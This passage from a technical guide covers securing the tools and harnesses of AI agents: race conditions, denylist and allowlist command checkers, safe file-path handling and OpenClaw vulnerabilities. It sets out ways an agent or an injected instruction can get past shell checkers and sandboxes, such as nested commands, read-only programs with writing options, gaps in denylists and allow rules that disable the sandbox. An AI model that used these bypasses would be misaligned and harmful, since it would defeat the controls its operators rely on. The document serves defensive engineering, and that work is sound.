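        program     = "/usr/bin/systemctl",
        arguments   = ["systemctl", "restart", "--", "site.service"],
        environment = {"PATH": "/usr/bin:/bin", "LC_ALL": "C"},
        output      = discard)
    drop_root_rights()
    reply(connection, "restarted" if status is 0 else "failed")
```

`kernel_user_id` queries the operating system's kernel for the account that opened the connection. The caller cannot forge this result, but it could write any name into the request. A process number would be a poor substitute because the kernel reuses it after the process exits. By the time the helper looks up the number, it may belong to a different program.

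This check identifies only the account. Any script that the agent launches also runs as `agent` and will pass, so the web application should have its own account. OpenSSH avoids the lookup because its monitor creates both ends of a private connection before starting the child, which inherits one end.

`read_copy` copies the request into the helper's own memory, and every later line uses that copy, so the caller cannot change the request after the helper has checked it. The size limit protects against a request long enough to exhaust memory or overrun a buffer.

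The comparison that follows covers the whole request, so extra text after the expected name no longer passes. Like OpenSSH's monitor, the helper stops at an invalid request instead of trying to repair it. A model will sometimes send a malformed request by mistake, but that ends only one connection, and the harness can report the error and let the model try again.

The lock and the time check prevent an agent from keeping the application down by restarting it over and over, if it follows an injected instruction to do so. The agent can still restart the application at a bad moment. Without the lock, two simultaneous requests could both read the old time and both go ahead. The lock lasts until the process ends. Five minutes is arbitrary, and the operator should choose an interval that suits the site.

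Most of the old faults disappear in `execute`:

- The full path names the program. With only the name `systemctl`, the system would search a list of directories, and a caller who could influence that list could substitute another program.
- The arguments form an array that goes to `systemctl` without a shell, which prevents the naive version's misread argument.
- The two hyphens mark the end of the options. They make no difference while the service name is fixed. If a later version let the caller choose among several services, a name that began with a hyphen could otherwise act as an option. Some programs ignore this marker, and it cannot make an argument safe if the program treats that argument as a file to write.
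- The environment is new and contains two values. Environment variables can tell a program which libraries to load or which settings file to read, so the helper should not pass on the caller's.
- The helper discards the program's output and replies with a fixed word or two, which cannot carry an attacker's text back to the model.

`drop_root_rights` gives up root permanently once nothing more needs it, so that a bug in later code does not run as root. The process must give up its extra groups first, then its main group and finally its user ID, because it cannot change its groups after it has stopped being root. It must also confirm that each step succeeded. Here only the reply comes afterwards, so the gain is small. It would be larger in a helper that went on to parse a file or format a report.

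A correct restart still runs whatever `site.service` specifies. If the agent can edit that definition or the application's program file, it can choose the code and then run it by requesting a permitted restart. The same applies if a configuration file can name a module for the application to load. `write_config` and `restart` together may therefore grant more than either seems to grant alone, which is another reason to replace `write_config` with an operation that sets only the upload limit.

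### Watson's result on outside checkers

The helper copies a request before checking it so that the caller can't change the request after the check. *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) showed that attackers could bypass security software that didn't do this properly by changing a system call's arguments after they had been checked.

A system call wrapper is code that intercepts a program's requests to the kernel, inspects the arguments and can refuse the call. In theory it meets Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor, because it runs with the kernel's own protection, intercepts every system call and can be small.

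A wrapper can approve one file path while the kernel opens another. A program passes a number directly, but for something longer, such as a path, it passes an address in its own memory. The wrapper copies the path from that address and checks it. The kernel then copies the path again and uses the second copy. Another thread of the same program can change the memory between the two copies.

Watson found at least one flaw of this type in 16 of the 23 wrappers shipped with one toolkit. The attack also defeated Sysjail, a tool meant to contain processes running as root. The time between the two copies ranged from about 5,000 processor cycles to more than 430,000, and it was longest where a separate process made the decision. Watson's attacks succeeded every time, regardless of the interval. They also worked on a single processor, because the kernel may pause in the middle of a call to fetch memory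 from disk. Some attacks falsified what was logged as well as what was checked.

The wrappers that withstood attack relied on the system call number or on the kernel's own record of the process's rights. The attacking program could not rewrite either one between the check and the use. The helper has the same advantage because it relies on a user ID supplied by the kernel.

Several fixes kept the wrappers in place. One made the program's memory read-only during a call, but this disrupted legitimate programs that kept other data near the arguments, and Watson found holes in the protection. Another cached a copy of the arguments in the kernel for all later reads, which was considerably slower. Watson preferred two deeper changes. The program can send its arguments as one complete message that both the checker and the kernel use, or the check can move into the kernel, to the point where the kernel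 uses the object and can lock it. Linux Security Modules, a framework for adding access rules to the Linux kernel, does the second.

A message fixes only part of the problem. Watson distinguishes between changing an argument's value and changing what the value refers to. A path can stay the same while a symbolic link along it is redirected, so a tool that accepts paths needs further protection.

When a checker sits outside the program it guards, the program must therefore use the same copy that the checker examined and interpret it the same way. The restart helper meets both conditions because it holds the request in its own memory and builds the argument array itself. AgentBouncer and other tools that intercept an agent's system calls need to establish which copy the kernel finally uses.

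An early version of Jing did not meet the first condition for files. It verified only the description of an approved action, so the agent could swap the file between approval and execution. The repaired version records a digest of the file's bytes and recomputes it just before execution. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent runtime that follows the same rule and also prohibits any party from both writing the bytes and running them.

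### Denylists for agents that need a shell

A helper with a few typed operations suits an agent whose jobs the operator knows in advance. A coding agent needs compilers, test programs and search tools in combinations that nobody has listed, so its harness usually gives it a shell and tries to sort the commands. The harness refuses commands that match a denylist, runs those that match an allowlist and refers the rest to the user or a second model.

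Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, argue that security in this arrangement depends mostly on the denylist, because users approve 93% of the commands referred to them. They set out to measure how well real denylists work.

The researchers searched GitHub for projects' settings files for three agents and found 24,453 repositories with denylists for Claude Code, 1,253 for OpenCode and 142 for Codex. They took a random sample of 1,000 for Claude Code and ended up with 573 for OpenCode and 136 for Codex, making 1,709 lists with 13,332 rules. Nearly all the lists came from small projects, and only 11 came from projects with 1,000 or more GitHub stars.

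Nobody can tell from a list of forbidden commands what its author meant to block, so Chen and Lin approximated it. They defined seven operations by their effect on files: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. If a list blocks at least one command that performs an operation, they assume its author meant to block that operation. The list is fragile if it allows another command on the machine that has the same effect.

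To find such commands, Chen and Lin gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the documentation of each program in a standard Debian Linux installation. The model proposed arguments that might make the program perform one of the seven operations. Their software then ran each proposal in a sandbox with a planted file to check whether it worked. For reading, for instance, a secret token from the file had to appear in the output. When a proposal failed, the model received the error message and could revise the proposal up to five times. The whole evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model fees, which an attacker could also afford.

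Depending on the operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists that tried to block it missed at least one command. Popular projects did somewhat better for four of the seven operations, but the miss rate stayed above 44.4% in every group of projects and above 46.2% for every agent. The automatic mode of Anthropic's Claude Code has a built-in list of commands that can run arbitrary code, and it always sends those commands to a second model for review. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a standard text-processing language that can start a shell, and reported this to Anthropic.

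Completing a list by hand would be a large job. An author would have to add these numbers of commands to block each operation fully on the test machine.

| Operation | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 217 | 200–222 |
| Create a file | 98 | 63–180 |
| Write to a file | 97 | 5–106 |
| Delete a file | 54 | 38–58 |
| Copy a file | 39 | 27–40 |
| Change ownership | 11 | 7–12 |
| Change permissions | 3 | 1–13 |

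A blocklist needs 180 more entries on average, and as many as 603, to fully block the operations it is already meant to block. Installing a new program may require another.

Chen and Lin say they confirmed two root causes. The first is that list authors do not know the rarer commands. Programs that rank lower in Debian's usage statistics were more likely to get past the lists, although popularity made almost no difference for deletion. The second is that list authors leave out programs with several uses because they need them for harmless work. Programs that perform more than one of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for the rest.

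The evidence for versatility is weaker than they suggest. Their count adds up all seven operations, so a program that performs several has more chances to appear in it, whatever the authors were thinking. Their case against a third explanation, that some programs' abilities are hidden, has a similar weakness. They found more bypasses among programs whose short documentation mentions the operation (40.1% against 5.7%), but those programs are also the most likely to be able to perform it.

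These doubts concern why the lists fail and don't change the measured failure rates. If anything, the rates are too low, since the model probably missed some commands and the study ignored network access. A more serious objection is that some lists may ban the obvious deletion command only to prevent accidents. Such a list serves that purpose even if it misses many obscure alternatives, but a wrapper should not rely on it to stop an attacker.

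### Why an allowlist can fail as well

An allowlist reverses the default, so a command that nobody thought of goes to the user or gets refused. This is a much better starting point, but the checker still has to know what a command will do. A harness that approves a string and then hands it to a shell meets only the first of the two conditions that follow from Watson's work, because the shell receives the same text but may interpret it differently than the checker does.

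*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) traces three allowlist flaws in that agent to the assumption that a checker can identify a command by splitting up its text. The developers had filed and patched the flaws as separate bugs in February. In one of them, the checker and the shell interpreted a backslash at the end of a line differently, and the checker missed a second command nested inside the first.

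*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) counted 171 public advisories about bypasses of this kind of approval between July 2025 and October 2026, 113 of them for OpenClaw. Li then tested eight coding agents, including Codex, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe. For each test command, Li ran the product's unmodified checker and separately ran the command in an isolated container, recording which programs started and which files changed. Li counted a violation when the checker allowed a command whose real effects broke the policy.

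Some violations came from parsing. Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe both use a public library to split shell text into commands, and a defect in the library can make it treat a second command as part of an argument to the first. The deny rules are then never applied to the second command, even if they explicitly ban it. Qwen Code's checker did recognize a nested command and required user approval, but a rule allowing the outer command then overrode that requirement.

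Most of the agents had more trouble with commands they parsed correctly. Many programs that people use only to read files can also write them. A program that removes repeated lines may accept a second file name and write its output there, and a search tool may have an option that starts another program to prepare its input. Certain environment variables can have similar effects. Li assembled 55 cases from programs on a read-only allowlist. Continue's checker allowed 9 of them and Mistral Vibe's allowed 20, although Mistral Vibe has handwritten guards for 15 programs. The other six allowed between 39 and 47.

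Li also had two current models operate the real products, and prohibited effects occurred with all 16 combinations of product and model. In two of the 16, the product's default setting permitted any command, so no rule had failed. The trials show that the flaws can be triggered in the finished products, but they do not measure how often an injected instruction would exploit them, because the prompts asked for the test commands directly.

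### Grammar, refusal and confinement

The most direct fix for programs with dangerous options is a grammar of permitted arguments. For each program, it lists the options the caller may use, how many file names may follow and which variables the caller may set. For example, it could allow `uniq`, which removes repeated lines, to take only one file name. Any option the grammar doesn't list stays forbidden, including one that its author forgot or that a new version of the program adds. Mistral Vibe's guards are meant to detect dangerous uses instead, which makes them a small-scale denylist.

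The checker deals with the other cause by refusing whatever it cannot parse. It accepts only a small part of the shell's language, which it can parse fully, and turns the text into a list of programs and argument arrays. The harness runs those arrays directly, as the restart helper does, so the original text never goes to a shell.

Li combined the two repairs, a parser and argument grammars for 20 common programs, in a system called ShellPlan. A prototype with only the parser still allowed 32 of the 55 cases, so neither repair is enough alone. The finished version allowed none of 4,174 harmful test commands. On a separate set of ordinary commands, it allowed none of the 316 that were not read-only and held back 12 of the 161 read-only ones. Codex's checker allowed 2 commands that were not read-only and held back 37 read-only ones.

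Li designed both ShellPlan and most of the attacks, so the perfect scores deserve some caution. Audits of two earlier versions found a total of 14 security flaws, and an audit of the final version still found an unusual arrangement of files that ShellPlan misjudged. Code that makes decisions about shell commands is hard to write, even for someone who has studied how such code fails.

A strict wrapper also stops agents from finishing some harmless tasks. With no person available to approve commands, ten models completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks under ShellPlan and 93 without any gate. Most of the loss came from four smaller models, which completed 18 of 40 tasks under ShellPlan, while six leading models completed 56 of 60. In recorded sessions from one agent, OpenHands, ShellPlan accepted none of the 108 read-only steps because every command began by changing directory, which the parser did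 not support. With a second model acting as judge instead, 87 of the 100 harmless tasks were completed, but 6 of 90 attacks succeeded, compared with none under ShellPlan. The judge also took about six seconds per task, compared with about a millisecond for ShellPlan.

Agents often respond to a refusal by trying something else. In 38 of the 54 harmless runs in which ShellPlan refused a command, the agent changed its command and tried again. Such retries are useful with a strict allowlist, because the agent moves toward a form that the checker can parse, but under a denylist they may lead the agent to one of the 217 ways of reading a file that the list omits.

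Neither a grammar nor a strict parser can limit a program whose purpose is to run other code. A test runner executes whatever the repository contains, however harmless its arguments look. When Li's policy permitted a test runner, 44 of 398 approved commands had effects that the policy did not allow, all of them from the test runner. An operator who needs such a program must confine it with a sandbox. Rashidi's survey found no isolation paper that had retested its defense against the kinds of bypass that defeat denylists, but Li's work supplies one such test, in which Codex's read-only sandbox, used alone, prevented lasting file changes in all 55 cases.

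Jing's results also suggest that confinement provides much of the protection. Attacks succeeded in 98.3% of cases when the agent's actions ran directly and in 7.7% under the full system, which wrongly refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. In two versions that differed only in the sandbox, attacks succeeded 30.8% and 7.7% of the time. The 7.7% figure relies partly on a model of how the sandbox behaves. Running 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox gave nearly the same total, although the two methods disagreed about many individual cases.

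This helps only if the checker and the sandbox are independent. In the version of Codex that Li tested, a command that matched the user's allow rules ran without the sandbox, even when the user had selected read-only mode. The rules switched the sandbox off in 39 of the 55 cases it would otherwise have contained. Li proposes that approval should never loosen confinement, so that a command the checker has misjudged still runs inside the limits the user chose.

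## How should a tool check a file path?

Unlike the restart helper, most tools that read and edit files have to interpret a file name. Copying the name before checking it is not enough, because the name can still come to refer to a different file.

### Names and files

To open `/etc/site/conf.d/upload.conf`, the operating system starts at the top of the directory tree, looks up `etc`, looks up `site` inside it, and continues to the last component. Each directory entry connects a name to an inode, the record that represents the file. If an entry is a symbolic link, the system follows the path stored in the link. The system repeats this lookup each time a program gives it a path, so the result can differ between calls.

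Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, describe the inode as the ground truth and the mapping from paths to files as mutable. Access rights also depend on the path, since a user needs permission to pass through every directory along it. A check on a path therefore describes the file system only as it was when the check ran, and a later write affects whatever file the path leads to by then.

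How much this matters depends on who can change the directories. In *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, a post on the Go programming language's blog, Neil (2025) considers checking the text of a path enough if no attacker has access to the local file system. But attackers can get such access indirectly, for example by supplying an archive that contains a symbolic link. Agents make this more likely, because a repository can also contain links, and an agent with a shell can create them if it follows an injected instruction. Developers of file tools for agents should assume that an attacker can change the workspace while the tool is running.

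### The usual check

Many tools check a path roughly like this:

```
check_path(path):
    path = normalize(path)            # remove "." and ".."
    real = resolve_links(path)
    if real does not start with allowed_directory:
        refuse
    return real                       # the tool opens this path later
```

Every line can go wrong.

The path to one file can be spelled many ways, and the tool and the operating system may interpret a spelling differently. Normalizing the path as text turns `a/../b` into `b`. Unix resolves `a` first, and if `a` is a link, `..` leads to the parent of the link's target. Neil points out that on Windows, certain reserved names refer to devices instead of files, and a path that begins with a single backslash is relative to the current drive, so Go's test for absolute paths returns false. Windows and macOS also usually ignore case in file names. These differences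 are the biggest problem for a rule that refuses particular names, since it has to cover every spelling.

If a tool checks only that a path string begins with the permitted directory `/srv/project`, it also accepts the neighboring directory `/srv/project-backup`. Anthropic's filesystem MCP server, which lets agents read and write files in a list of permitted directories, had this flaw. Its maintainers disclosed it as CVE-2025-53110 in GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025). VulDB's *Submit #803495*, a user submission to a vulnerability database, describes the same comparison in another developer's MCP file server. Comparing whole path components fixes the flaw, because the permitted directory's name must then be followed by a separator or the end of the string.

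**Resolving a file that does not exist yet.** A tool that creates files can't resolve the last component of a path when nothing exists there, so it usually checks the parent directory instead. Anthropic's server did this and made a second mistake, CVE-2025-53109, which the maintainers disclosed in GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025). The advisory describes only the effect, access to unintended files through symbolic links. Cymulate, the security company whose researcher Elad Beber found both flaws, explains the cause. The server resolved links and correctly raised an error when one led outside the permitted directories. But the surrounding code treated every error at that point as a sign that the file did not exist yet, so it checked the directory containing the link, found it permitted and allowed the operation.

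A tool should check the parent directory only after the specific error for a missing file, and should end the request on any other error. The maintainers fixed both flaws in version 2025.7.1. During one of Beber's tests, Claude wrote that its access to a directory outside the permitted list might be a "security vulnerability", but the server had already granted access.

A link can be dangerous even when the file it points to really is missing. *RaceGuard*, by Cowan, Beattie and colleagues, describes links to nonexistent files whose presence would matter, such as the file that blocks logins on a Unix machine. A privileged program that follows such a link does damage by creating the file, whatever it writes there.

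The tool opens the path only after the function has checked and returned it, which leaves a gap between the check and the opening. Correcting the comparison and the error handling would not close this gap. The naive `write_config` has the same gap, and the table shows how another process can exploit it.

| Moment | Root helper | Another process | Where the path leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | Puts a link on the path | Into `conf.d` |
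| 2 | Resolves the path and approves it | | Into `conf.d` |
| 3 | | Redirects the link | To a file that only root may change |
| 4 | Resolves the path again and writes | | To that other file |

The helper would do better to write to the path it resolved, because root owns every directory on the way to `conf.d`, so only root can put a link there. This would not help in an agent's workspace, where a hostile process could replace a directory in the resolved path with a link.

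### Why repeating the check fails

Programmers have known about this race for decades, mostly from setuid programs. These Unix programs run with the rights of their owner, often root, instead of those of the person who starts them. In 1979 Unix gained the `access` call, which let such a program check whether that person was allowed to use a file before opening it. This addressed the confused deputy problem but created a check-to-use race. Dean and Hu mention a public warning from 1993 about this fault in `xterm`, a common terminal program.

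In *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, Bishop and Dilger (1996) described the general problem, in which a name comes to refer to a different object between one use of the name and the next. They described a way to analyze programs for possible cases and found a race that nobody had reported. Programmers still had to fix the races themselves, and they had no portable replacement for `access`.

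An obvious idea is to check again after opening. Dean and Hu proved that no sequence of such checks can be secure under three assumptions:

- The program can judge the user's right to a file only by its path.
- No call both makes this judgment and returns a fixed reference to the file.
- The attacker can win every race against the program.

Their proof represents the program's calls as a string of *a*'s, which check access, and *o*'s, which do anything else, such as opening the file or reading its details. The attacker makes the path lead to a permitted file just before each *a* and to the forbidden file just after it. Every check then succeeds, and every *o* finds the same forbidden file, so the program has no inconsistency to detect. The argument also applies to a tool that checks whether a path lies inside a directory.

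Dean and Hu then gave up the third assumption. Real races are hard to win, they reasoned, so a program could make the attacker win many in a row. Their program calls `access` and opens the file, then repeats both calls *k* more times and confirms each time that it has opened the same inode. That makes 2*k* + 2 calls. The path must lead to a permitted file at every `access` and to the forbidden file at every opening, so the attacker has to change it between each pair of neighboring calls, which is 2*k* + 1 times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole attack succeeds with probability of about

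```
p^(2k + 1)
```

The program's work grows in proportion to *k*, while the attacker's chance shrinks exponentially, as it does when a cipher's key gets longer.

Dean and Hu's measurements looked encouraging. Against the ordinary, unrepeated sequence, their attack succeeded 14 times in a million attempts on a FreeBSD machine with one processor. On Linux it succeeded once in 500,000 attempts and then not at all in a further million. On a workstation from the early 1990s, it succeeded 1,316 times in a million. They attributed the difference to processors becoming much faster while the time a program runs before the system interrupts it had hardly changed, so a modern program was more likely to finish both calls without interruption. Machines with several processors were easier targets, with a *p* of roughly 0.1. At *k* = 7, which they suggested as a reasonable setting, the attacker would have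 to win 15 races, and 0.1 to the fifteenth power is 10⁻¹⁵.

A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues broke the scheme at that setting in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (2005). They won 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and all 100 on Solaris. If the 15 races were independent and equally hard, 92 wins in 100 would mean a *p* of about 0.994.

The formula was sound, but an attacker can raise *p* on a given machine. The attacker supplies the path, and can choose one whose lookups have to wait for the disk, which gives the attacker time to act. Dean and Hu had measured an attacker who guessed when to act, but Borisov and colleagues found ways to tell from outside the program when each of its calls had begun. Adding random delays, as Dean and Hu had recommended, did not stop the attack, and neither did making the calls in a random order. The attack still worked against more than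 100 rounds of checking. Borisov and colleagues concluded that privileged programs must never use `access`.

They expected their attack to get stronger as the speed gap between processors and disks grew. Solid-state drives have since narrowed that gap, so the exact figures may not apply to current machines. But the attacker still chooses the path and can usually try again. Later work gives little reason to hope for a better probabilistic scheme. Cai, Gui and Johnson (2009) broke another one, published the year before, as well as a kernel-based detector meant to identify races as they happened. They recommended using provably secure methods.

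### One call that checks and opens

Dean and Hu's theorem still holds, and its second assumption suggests a fix. If a single call both applies the rule and returns a reference to the file, the attacker has no gap between check and use. A file descriptor can serve as this reference because it keeps referring to the same open file whatever happens to the file's name.

One version of the repair works on older systems. A privileged program starts a child process, which permanently gives up its extra rights, opens the file and passes the descriptor back. The kernel therefore applies the user's rights when the child opens the file. Dean and Hu considered this sound but slow. It suits a tool that should access only what its user can access, but it does not work for the web server's helper, which must write files that `agent` cannot.

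Linux has offered a more direct method since version 5.6. The call `openat2` takes a descriptor for a directory, a path relative to that directory, and rules for the lookup. According to the Linux manual pages' *openat2(2)*, these are the rules that matter most for a file tool:

| Rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | The lookup fails if any step leaves the directory |
| `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | The lookup fails at any symbolic link |
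| `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` | The lookup fails at special links, found mostly under `/proc`, that can lead out of a container |
| `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | The lookup fails where another file system, or another view of the same one, is attached |

The kernel applies the rules while it follows the path, so the tool doesn't have to compare strings or predict how the system will interpret them. The same call can create the file, so a missing last component needs no special handling. With `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, symbolic links that stay inside the directory still work, but any absolute link makes the lookup fail. `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` is stricter and will break projects that use links for ordinary purposes. The older `O_NOFOLLOW` flag is a poor substitute because it rejects a link only in the last component and follows links in earlier components.

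If `openat2` returns `EXDEV`, the path leads outside the directory or across a forbidden boundary, and the tool should refuse the request. `EAGAIN` means that the kernel could not rule out an escape through `..`, perhaps because someone moved a directory during the lookup. The tool may try again, but it should give up after a few attempts. It should never fall back on an ordinary open, even on an older kernel that lacks `openat2`.

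Writing an equivalent of the Linux rule by hand is risky. FreeBSD's first attempt, the `O_BENEATH` flag, had a bug that made it effectively insecure, and FreeBSD 13 replaced it with a flag that behaves like the Linux rule. Go programmers can use `os.Root`, added in version 1.24. A program opens a root directory once and gives every later file name relative to it. On Unix, `os.Root` uses descriptors to walk the path one component at a time and rejects any link that would lead outside the root. This is slower than an ordinary open when a path has many components. Neil's rule of thumb is that code that joins a fixed directory to a name from elsewhere should probably use `os.Root` instead.

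### Working on the open file

A file inside the right directory may still be the wrong kind of file. The tool can find out by asking the system about the descriptor, and the answer then concerns the file it will actually read. A tool that reads files from an agent's workspace might look like this:

```
read_file(path):
    file = open_beneath(workspace, path, read_only, do_not_wait,
                        no_magic_links, no_other_mounts)
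    info = describe(file)             # asks about the open file, not the name
    if info.type is not "regular file" or info.link_count > 1:
        refuse
    return read(file, at_most = 1 MB)
```

`do_not_wait` keeps the tool from hanging if the name belongs to a pipe that nobody is writing to.

Checking the link count guards against hard links. A hard link is a second directory entry for the same inode, so it has no target to resolve and no lookup rule can detect it. If a hostile process can create a hard link in the workspace to a file elsewhere on the same disk, `RESOLVE_BENEATH` will accept it because the link's path is inside the workspace. A link count above one shows that the file has another directory entry. Refusing every such file will also block some harmless ones, because some package managers save space with hard links.

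Inspecting a file after opening it works only if opening it does no harm. Dean and Hu give the example of a tape drive that rewinds when a program opens it. With an ordinary file, a program that asks the system to empty the file while opening it destroys the contents before it can inspect them. A contributor to Bugtraq, a security mailing list, similarly objected that if the call may create the file, the damage may already have occurred before the check, and the program may not be able to tell whether to delete the file. A tool that changes an existing file in place should therefore open it without creating or emptying it, inspect it through the descriptor, and only then write through the same descriptor.

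It is usually better for the tool to write a new temporary file in the same directory and rename it over the old one than to change the file in place. A rename within one file system is atomic, so a program that opens the file gets either the complete old version or the complete new one. The rename also doesn't follow symbolic links, so if the old name was one, the new file replaces the link and leaves its target unchanged. If the old name was a hard link, the file's other names keep the old contents.

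A tool must keep the directory fixed throughout a write. In March 2026 the maintainers of OpenClaw disclosed a flaw in which their code checked the destination of a write but did not tie the temporary file to a verified parent directory. GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-mj4p-rc52-m843* (2026) explains that if the parent path changed at the wrong moment, the temporary file could be created outside the permitted area, before the well-guarded final step. The tool should use the same directory descriptor to create the temporary file and to rename it.

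### Mount points and other platforms

An administrator can mount a second file system, or a directory from elsewhere, at any point in the tree. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` and `os.Root` both follow such a mount, because the path never leaves the permitted directory by name. Neil considers this acceptable because creating a mount normally requires root privileges, and `os.Root` is meant to defend against what ordinary users can do. That reasoning holds for the web server but is weaker for an agent in a container, where whoever set up the container may have mounted a host directory and forgotten about it. `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` is a sensible default there, unless the workspace contains mounts the agent needs.

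Go's source-code documentation (2024) lists further gaps in `os.Root`. It does not prevent a program from accessing device files or the special files in `/proc`. On Unix, its functions for changing a file's permissions, owner or timestamps also have a race condition, which occurs if someone replaces the file with a link during the call. A program that already has the file open should make these changes through the file descriptor.

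How securely a tool can check a file path depends partly on its platform. Windows and most Unix systems let a program hold a directory open and work relative to it. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, lacks the file functions needed to do this, and Go's documentation warns that `os.Root` cannot guarantee containment on that platform. This is a problem for agents because much of their tooling, including Anthropic's filesystem server, runs on Node.js. Developers can move the file operations into a small helper written in another language, or rely on a sandbox to contain the process if a path check fails.

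### OpenClaw's race

OpenClaw's maintainers have fixed this kind of fault several times. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026) covers CVE-2026-44112, a race in the code that writes files for OpenShell, one of the sandboxes OpenClaw can use. A process could swap a symbolic link between the check and the write, causing the write to land outside the host directory the sandbox was supposed to use. The flaw affected versions up to 2026.4.21.

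OpenClaw 2026.4.22 checks the resolved target against the permitted root, refuses symbolic links in the parent directories and at the end of the path, and writes through functions limited to that root. The limited functions matter most because the two checks alone would only have narrowed the gap. The same release fixed a related flaw in reading files. According to the advisory, as reproduced by Corgea, OpenClaw now opens the file without following links where the platform allows it, then checks the open descriptor against the root. It also rejects unsafe hard links. On platforms that cannot report where a descriptor leads, it examines each parent directory more strictly.

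Estimates of the write race's severity differ widely. The maintainers' advisory scores it 6.0 out of 10 and rates the attack complexity as high. The public vulnerability record, OSV's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026), scores it 8.4 on the same scale and rates the complexity as low. The scores also assume different amounts of damage, but the low complexity rating seems more reasonable. Borisov and colleagues showed that an attacker need not rely on luck to hit the brief gap in a race, and code running in an agent's sandbox can make unlimited attempts.

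Between March 13 and May 4, 2026, the maintainers published at least five advisories about file operations that could cross the sandbox's boundary. Besides the three already described, GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-xvx8-77m6-gwg6* (2026) concerns the final step of a write, which the code had not tied to a fixed directory, and GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-cwf8-44x6-32c2* (2026) concerns symbolic links followed while copying files between the host and the sandbox. A developer who fixes one function at a time can easily miss another that needs fixing. It is safer to send every file operation through one small module that accepts a directory descriptor and a relative name, and to forbid the rest of the program from opening files by path.

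### The configuration write, rewritten

The web server's helper can avoid most of these problems by not accepting a path. Its agent needs to change the upload limit, so the request carries only a number.

```
# At start-up, the root service opens the directory once.
conf_dir = open_directory("/etc/site/conf.d")
require: root owns conf_dir, and no other account can write to it

set_upload_limit(megabytes):
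    if megabytes is not a whole number from 1 to 100:
        refuse
    text = "max_upload_mb = " + decimal(megabytes) + newline
    replace_file(conf_dir, "upload-limit.conf", text)

replace_file(dir, name, text):        # the agent cannot request this directly
    temp = ".new-" + random_name()
    file = open_at(dir, temp, write_only, create = only_if_absent)
    try:
        write_all(file, text)
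        set_permissions(file, root_writes_others_read)
        flush_to_disk(file)
        rename_at(dir, temp, dir, name)
    on error:
        remove_at(dir, temp)
        refuse
    flush_to_disk(dir)
```

The helper also builds the file's text itself. The limit of 100 megabytes is arbitrary.

`only_if_absent` makes the call fail if anything already has the temporary name, including a symbolic link whose target does not exist. The rename replaces the old file along with its owner and permissions, so the helper sets permissions on the new file through its descriptor. It flushes the new file to disk before the rename because a crash could otherwise leave an empty file under the final name. The web application must ignore names that begin with `.new-`, or it might load a half-written file.

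In Go, the corresponding functions are the `OpenFile` and `Rename` methods of `os.Root`. `WriteFile` is more convenient but worse here, because it empties the existing file before refilling it, and the application could read the file in between.

The code is safe only if root owns `conf.d`. If another account could write to that directory, it could replace the temporary file just before the rename and so choose what the application reads. The root service checks the owner through the descriptor, but every directory above `conf.d` must also belong to root. Otherwise, someone could have substituted a different root-owned directory before the service started.

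To let the agent edit several settings, an operator can add an operation for each one, or have the request name an entry from a fixed list and the helper translate that entry into a file name. A coding agent's editing tool cannot work this way, because it has to accept paths that nobody has listed. It should split off the path's last component, open the parent directory with `openat2` and the rules above, and pass that directory's descriptor to `replace_file`. The tool can then guarantee that its text goes into a file it created in the workspace. It cannot guarantee that the final name will still refer to that file a moment later, because the agent's other processes can write to the same workspace.

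An atomic replacement also does not detect edits that someone else made after the agent read the file. If the operator raises the limit by hand during that time, the agent's write silently undoes the change, even though every lookup went to the right file.

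## What if the world changes between two tool calls?

An agent's write can undo an operator's change to an upload limit because of a check-to-use race in the agent's plan. One tool call reads a balance, a record or a web page, the model processes the result, and a later call acts on information that may be out of date. This can happen even if neither tool has a bug.

### Why the gap lasts for seconds

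Races inside wrappers and file tools last a tiny fraction of a second, but the gap between two tool calls is longer because the model has to run. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured an average of 1.70 seconds between a read call and the write call that depended on it. Agents that work through a screen are slower. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks and found that the gap between the screenshot and the click averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. If a person has to approve the action, the gap can last hours.

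The model cannot notice a change between two tool calls. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the result of a read as a fixed premise. The harness adds the result to the model's context, and the model keeps using it until another call reads the record again or the harness reports a change.

Locks inside the tools do not prevent a record from changing between the two calls. The reading tool can lock the record during the read, and the writing tool can lock it during the write, but each releases its lock when its call returns. Neither tool holds a lock while the model generates the next call.

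The harness could keep the record locked from the read to the write, but everyone else who needs the record would have to wait for the model. Lyu and colleagues tried this on ten workloads in which several agents competed for the same resources. When each agent held its locks until it finished, agents waited for each other's locks 0.81 times per trial on average, and running them in parallel was only 1.04 times as fast as running them one after another. The other classical method lets agents work without locks and restarts any agent whose data has gone out of date. It was slower than running the agents one after another and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

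*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends locking before the read when a wasted model run would be worse than a missed chance to work on the contested item. In its design, an agent that can't get the lock drops the operation instead of waiting. That seems sensible for records that agents rarely compete for. The lock needs a time limit because an agent may crash while holding it. But the lock can then expire before the agent writes, so the write also needs its own check.

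### An early measurement

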